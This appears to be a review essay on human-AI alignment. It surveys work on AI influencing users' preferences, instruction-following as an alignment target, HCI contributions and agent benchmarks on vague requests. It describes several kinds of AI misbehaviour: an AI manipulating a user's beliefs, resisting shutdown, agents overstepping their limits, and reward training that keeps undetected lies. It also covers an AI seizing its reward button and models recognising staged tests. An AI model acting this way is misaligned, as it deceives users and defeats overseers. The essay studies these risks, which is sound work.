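Other researchers have since taken up the idea that people and AI change each other. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers and criticised the habit of treating alignment as static and one-way. They add "aligning humans to AI", meaning helping people to understand, criticise and adapt to AI systems. *Position* (2025), a later paper by the same group, calls for a clear shared definition of alignment. It chooses human values as the target, meaning what one morally ought to do as individuals or society define it.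 This names the author's "something bigger", but somebody still has to choose the values. The reply also proposes that the person and the AI both move towards something outside them, whereas in this group's approach the person partly adapts to the AI.

### When the machine can change the aim

An AI that helps form a person's intentions can also steer them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting θ change over time, partly in response to the AI's actions. In its example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates exposure at −100, but one exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero and the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, it will convert him, because the total returns to zero after two exposures and is positive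 from the third onwards. Bob approves of this once he has been converted.

The obvious remedy is to go by Bob's original preferences, but this can fail too. Derek wants above all to be a poet, and if he becomes one he will hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to write and then keeps him at it, miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose evaluation counts:

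| Whose evaluation counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Lets the AI do anything that wins over the final judge |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old aims, or make the person miserable in pursuing them |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving that development, and can still reward bad influence |
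| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May permit almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | Still favours clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Every possible version, none of whom may do worse than with an inactive AI | May permit only inaction |

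They conclude that all of these either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. We can't tell from the mathematics alone whether an influence is undesirable, because the same numbers could also describe one we'd welcome, such as a teacher's influence on a pupil who hates the piano until it starts to go well.

This is a serious problem for the reply's proposal. Suppose an AI trained with rewards for how satisfied users are in the end is helping the builder decide between the company and the hobby. It has a reason to favour the hobby, because a hobby is easier to finish. The builder might still sincerely say that the decision was hers. Requiring the person and the machine to settle into a desirable state together doesn't help much either, since Bob and his AI also settle into a state that Bob calls desirable.

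Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence as unavoidable and want to limit it. They model beliefs and preferences separately, which Carroll and colleagues don't, and object that the rule about every possible version would often recommend doing nothing. One of their limits caps how much the person may regret the outcome at the end. Bob's AI would satisfy this limit, because a converted Bob has no regrets. Ruling out that AI therefore depends largely on their further limits on manipulation.

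*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing the question people answer when they compare behaviours shifts the preferences they report, although the effect in one experiment was fairly small. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on such judgements.) This influence from the interface matters for Littman's approach because a designer who improves the format for stating preferences may also change the preferences people state.

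There is now direct evidence that using AI changes what people choose. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, some participants discussed personal topics with ChatGPT every day. The share of this group who would choose AI to discuss personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Preferences hardly changed among participants who discussed non-personal topics.

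Much of this could be learning. After the five-minute chats, people rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, including those who had wanted a human. They may have wanted good support all along and learned that an AI could provide it, just as the builder may only have learned that her business was harder than she thought. The studies don't distinguish this learning from a change in what people want from a conversation. They also relied on what participants said they would choose, without checking whom they later turned to.

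Users whose AI more often validated their feelings were also more likely to prefer AI at the end of the month. This is only a correlation, but a company could easily train an AI to validate feelings more often. An assistant also doesn't seem to need detailed knowledge of a person to influence them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people sought advice from language models every day for five days, found that several changes in how people related to the AI came mainly from repeated use and less from personalising the model. Removing an assistant's memory of its user would therefore probably leave much of its influence.

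## Instruction-following AI: what the talk anticipated and what an interface cannot secure

In 2021 few people could direct a capable machine just by telling it what to do in ordinary words. By 2023 this was common, because developers had learned to get language models, which predict text, to carry out requests.

The training uses several of the methods in Littman's talk. Developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate. They then show raters pairs of the model's own answers and ask which is better. Jessica Hullman, the computer scientist who wrote *Who understands alignment anyway*, points out that these raters often need no special experience and work from loose criteria such as "most helpful". A second model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the raters' choices, typically with the formula

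P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, A's score is one point higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

Users can now tell a system "don't go through red lights", which none of the three learning methods in the talk allowed, but developers still face the old problems. The training score now comes from human raters instead of being written by hand, but it is still a proxy for what developers want. If raters tend to like confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

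Users have also given up some certainty that the system will do what they tell it to. A simple home-automation system runs the rule its owner wrote, even if the rule is foolish. A language model usually infers what she meant, so she doesn't have to worry about the difference between "if" and "while", but it follows her instruction only because training made it likely to.

### Instruction-following as an alignment target

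Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, proposes making instruction-following the central goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, has in mind something like a good employee, who does what the boss means and checks when unsure. If the boss asks for more sales of one product, the employee doesn't increase them by taking sales from another product. Even when certain that the boss needs a holiday, the employee won't clear her calendar without asking.

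The machine in an assistance game tries to infer what a person wants, while Herd's AI only has to learn what people tend to mean by what they say, and then do it. Nobody has to settle what human values are before switching it on. The person in charge can tell it to stop, to predict the consequences of a plan before acting, or to be honest about its own aims. Herd thinks that telling it to be honest could help people find and repair its flaws while it is still too weak to do much damage, though not if it is already deceptive at its core.

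A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd thought developers were more likely to choose this target but would find it harder to reach. One reason is that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and solve difficult problems, and it is hard to predict how those aims would combine in a system that remembers its own conclusions about what its goals mean. Another is that people give bad instructions. A commenter on the post argued that an AI can't refuse sensibly without weighing the harm to others, so it will need good values sooner than Herd expects.

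Herd prefers to treat intent alignment as a stepping-stone to value alignment, in which the AI's own values are good. The first AGI would only have to follow instructions well enough to help people solve value alignment, which is harder. This plan depends heavily on whether people could tell good help from bad.

### When the person's aims change

This target suits someone like the wind monitor's builder, because she can say so when she decides she wants a hobby and not a company.

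The AI still has to accept the new instruction, and Herd points out that an AI whose top priority is the last instruction it received has a reason to resist the next one. If its top priority is fetching coffee, a change of goal would stop it from doing so. Herd therefore proposes making acceptance of future instructions the first priority and the current task the second. But an AI with those priorities has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could then no longer follow instructions, so shutting down on request has to rank above both. Herd admits that this ranked list feels like "a clumsy hack", though language models already balance several priorities fairly well. An AI that prioritizes future instructions may also try to influence them, as Bob's AI influenced his opinions.

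Long tasks are harder. Suppose the builder tells an AI in January to get her company funded, and leaves it to work. By April it has signed a lease and promised investors a delivery date. Her enthusiasm has been fading since February, but she hasn't noticed, just as the founders in the reply hadn't noticed their love of robotics, so she gives no new instruction. The AI can stop when she tells it to, but that won't release her from the lease.

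Herd's good employee would have consulted the builder before signing, because a good employee avoids plans that limit what the boss can ask for later. This works only if she thinks about the question each time. If she clicks "yes" from habit, she won't find out that she has changed her mind. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure that users of Anthropic's coding assistant approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, but Anthropic also considers approval fatigue a problem.

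*Intent alignment seems incoherent*, a 2025 LessWrong post, raises a more basic doubt, close to the one in the 2021 reply, about how an AI could turn one person's "giant mess of conflicting urges and drives" into a single intent. An instruction-following AI partly avoids this problem because the person sorts through those urges and drives herself when she decides what to say. The problem returns when her instructions conflict, or when the AI has to guess how she would want it to handle something she never considered.

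### What HCI has contributed

Terry and colleagues divide the work of directing an AI into specification, process and evaluation, using the example of a request to "write a TODO app". For specification, the AI describes what it plans to build, such as a basic JavaScript app with buttons to add and delete items, and the user corrects the plan before any work starts. She can also add constraints, such as code that a beginner could follow. For process, the AI shows a simplified outline of the program, which she can edit to change the real code. Terry and colleagues call such a separate, simpler account of what the AI does a "surrogate process". For evaluation, the AI runs the finished code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where she can see whether it works.

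Littman's home-automation research supports the first and third of these ideas, because people made fewer mistakes when software helped them see and correct what their rules did. The surrogate helps only to the extent that the real process follows it. Terry and colleagues limit their framework to one user and one AI, and deliberately leave out deceptive AI and specification gaming, where a system exploits flaws in its stated objective.

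HCI ideas have also shaped how researchers test language models. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own choices, starts from Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation. It gives models requests that lack crucial information, and a good answer asks for that information. A model loses four points out of ten if its questions don't target the most important missing information.

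Gilbert (2024) goes further and argues that alignment is simply human-centred computing, the broader field that studies how to fit technology to people. Gilbert suggests that we may not need the word "alignment". In a passage that a commenter quoted under Hullman's post, Gilbert says that this field has worked for over 40 years on questions such as whom a technology is for, how we know what they want, and how stable those wants are, the last of which is close to the reply's question.

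Hullman is more doubtful. She compares HCI researchers to a statistician who is hired to find the right technique for a scientist's messy data and replies that the scientist needed different data. This is useful advice, but few people in machine learning are looking for it. She also thinks machine learning researchers could probably design their own rating tasks, perhaps with help from psychophysics, the study of how people judge stimuli. She advises HCI researchers who want alignment done differently to learn machine learning.

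One of her own examples shows what machine learning would miss. Experts who used charts of disease outbreaks were concerned that some places collect much worse data than others, which no dataset recorded. This concerned them more than statistical uncertainty, which designers might assume they need to see. The concern came out in conversation with the experts, and better estimates of the statistical uncertainty wouldn't have revealed it.

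### What agents do with an incomplete request

Language models increasingly work as agents that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, which makes a misread request more serious. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose measuring the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the AI did. They describe two kinds of failure. An agent asked to deal with spam calls might change your phone number, which satisfies the words but isn't what you wanted. An agent asked to book a sold-out flight might break into the airline's database, which gets you the seat by means you'd never have allowed. They would weight each failure by the harm it does, and warn that an AI could get a perfect score by asking endless questions and never doing the job. The coefficient is so far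 only a proposal, with no scores.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured parts of this problem in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each of five models in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 20,160 runs. An unclear goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

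Huang and colleagues scored the agents partly on rules that nobody had told them, so that second drop doesn't mean the agents were disobedient. In one scheduling task, for example, the researchers deleted the sentence that put certain files off limits. The drop is better evidence that stating a rule works. Compliance can't fall below zero, so agents with complete instructions must have followed the rules in at least 73% of runs. But if a user leaves a rule out, the agent may finish the job with no sign that anything went wrong.

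Questions from the agent wouldn't catch most of these cases. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the average result for the same task with complete instructions, and they left the other runs unchanged. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of runs and asks a question in another 10%, all of which fail. If it succeeds 80% of the time with complete instructions, asking would raise its success rate to 28%. They estimated that questions would get much of the unfinished work done but wouldn't prevent most of the broken constraints, since an agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists has no reason to ask about it.

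Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on 2,208 versions of 69 software maintenance tasks. An instruction might name the exact branch of code to delete, or just say "the old one" when several would fit. When the agents acted, they touched the wrong thing or did more than they should in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. They did much worse when the target was vague, and were hardly more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would spread to other people's systems. The researchers turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve each action, so users who keep those prompts on and read them might get better results.

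Models ask more questions when users tell them to. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users. On tasks that called for an action, they asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review things first, compared with 16% where the user told them to go ahead. Without such an instruction, they rarely ask, and often ask about the wrong thing. On tasks that called for information, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models and tasks, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said.

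The simulated users' answers had problems too. About 78% added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. That could be a fault in the simulation, but the LessWrong reply's author might say that real people also decide what they want when asked.

Developers can train models to ask better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone left models asking about everything or asking vaguely. They therefore reward a question by how much the user's reply helps a separate, fixed model to predict the correct answer:

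reward = log P(correct answer | request and reply) − log P(correct answer | request).

A reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 earns log 4, or about 1.39, and one that leaves it unchanged earns zero. A second reward teaches the model when to ask. *HiL-Bench* (2026) reports that training on a similar score also improved agents' results on programming and database tasks. That score combines the share of real gaps an agent asks about with the share of its questions that were needed. An agent that asks 20 questions to find all four gaps scores 0.33 out of 1.

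Instead of users having to write complete instructions, developers have to write a reward for the AI asking good questions. This seems better, because a developer can test one reward on thousands of requests, and no user could check her own instructions that thoroughly.

### Understanding an instruction without wanting to follow it

All of this concerns whether the AI knows what the person means. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined a powerful AI that contains a component with its own goal and is smart enough to manipulate people to achieve it. The commenter couldn't see how a better interface would help. Hullman replied that HCI covers much more than the final layer of a system. That is fair, but user research wouldn't reveal such a goal either.

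Steven Byrnes has developed this objection in the most detail, though he wasn't writing about Littman's talk. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes (2025) imagines an AI that wants only for a person to press a button. The person gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if she can later withdraw $1 billion. She will wait a year before pressing it so that lawyers and accountants can look for anything shady. The AI understands her perfectly and does the work because that is the best way to get the button pressed. Once it can seize the button or brainwash her, obeying is no longer the best way, even though her instructions are just as clear as before.

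Byrnes calls this a terrible plan but expects people to be tempted by it, since it would make a lot of money until it failed. He also considers asking such an AI for a better alignment plan, much like Herd's stepping-stone. The AI might produce a convincing plan that doesn't work, and experts already disagree strongly about which plans are good. Herd's AI would do better here if it really wanted to follow instructions, but people would still need a way to know that it did.

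Ordinary training might produce an AI with the wrong motive even if nobody builds a button. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes considers rewards that depend only on what an AI visibly does, as nearly all rewards in use do. Such a reward can punish only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose a convenient lie earns 2 points from pleased raters but loses 10 if they catch it. If they catch every clumsy lie and one careful lie in twenty, a clumsy lie loses 8 points on average and a careful one gains 1.5, while honesty earns nothing. Training removes the clumsy lies and keeps the careful ones. With a penalty of 50, those careful lies would lose points on average too, but a lie that raters catch one time in a hundred would still gain 1.5.

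Developers could set traps by giving the AI fake chances to break rules and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes compares this to a prisoner whom the guards catch escaping several times. The prisoner learns which escapes fail but still wants to leave, so he will walk out if the guards later disappear and the door is open. Byrnes admits that his argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy.

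Byrnes and Littman partly agree. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Littman saw the same gap, but he asked what people can express, while Byrnes asks what goals the machine will end up with. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows which reward would make a powerful AI care about people. He suggests studying the human brain, whose innate drives produce compassion at least sometimes, apparently by responding to a person's thoughts as well as visible behaviour.

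### Whether today's models are evidence

Many people think language models have already weakened this objection. These models usually carry out instructions as well as understand them, and Herd describes outright failures to obey as rare. People once expected a general AI to resist shutdown and pursue its own goals, and these systems mostly don't. They argue that if getting an AI to care about instructions was supposed to be the hard part, a system that reliably acts on them should make us more hopeful.

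Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, answers that today's models are "no evidence either way" about the superintelligence he fears. He thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. An AI that could go far beyond human knowledge would instead have to search for whatever actions achieve its goals, and he expects any system that works like that to be ruthless by default. Language models have done a good deal of original work since he wrote this in February 2026. On his view that isn't reassuring, because it would suggest that they now rely less on imitation.

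A commenter objected that models which start from human imitation might keep roughly human goals as they become more capable. The commenter argued that humans also plan to get what they want, but most have social instincts that keep them from being ruthless. Byrnes replied that further training would gradually dilute what a model learned from people. He had already noted in the 2025 post that models trained with rewards for checkable answers, such as correct solutions to maths problems, often lied and cheated.

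The behaviour of weak models is some evidence against the pessimists, so "no evidence either way" is too strong. If these models had fought every attempt to switch them off, that would have supported the pessimists, so the fact that they don't must count against them, though perhaps only a little. Suppose a model whose goal is to follow instructions would behave well in 95% of tests, and one whose goal is only a good score would do so in 80%, because it is too weak to gain much by misbehaving. Someone who thought the two equally likely should, after one good test, put the first at 54%. More tests of the same kind add less than they seem to, because a model that behaves well for the wrong reason in one test will usually do so in the next.

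We learn more from a test if the AI could gain by misbehaving and believes nobody would find out. Developers can stage such situations, but Byrnes expects a very powerful AI to recognise them as staged.
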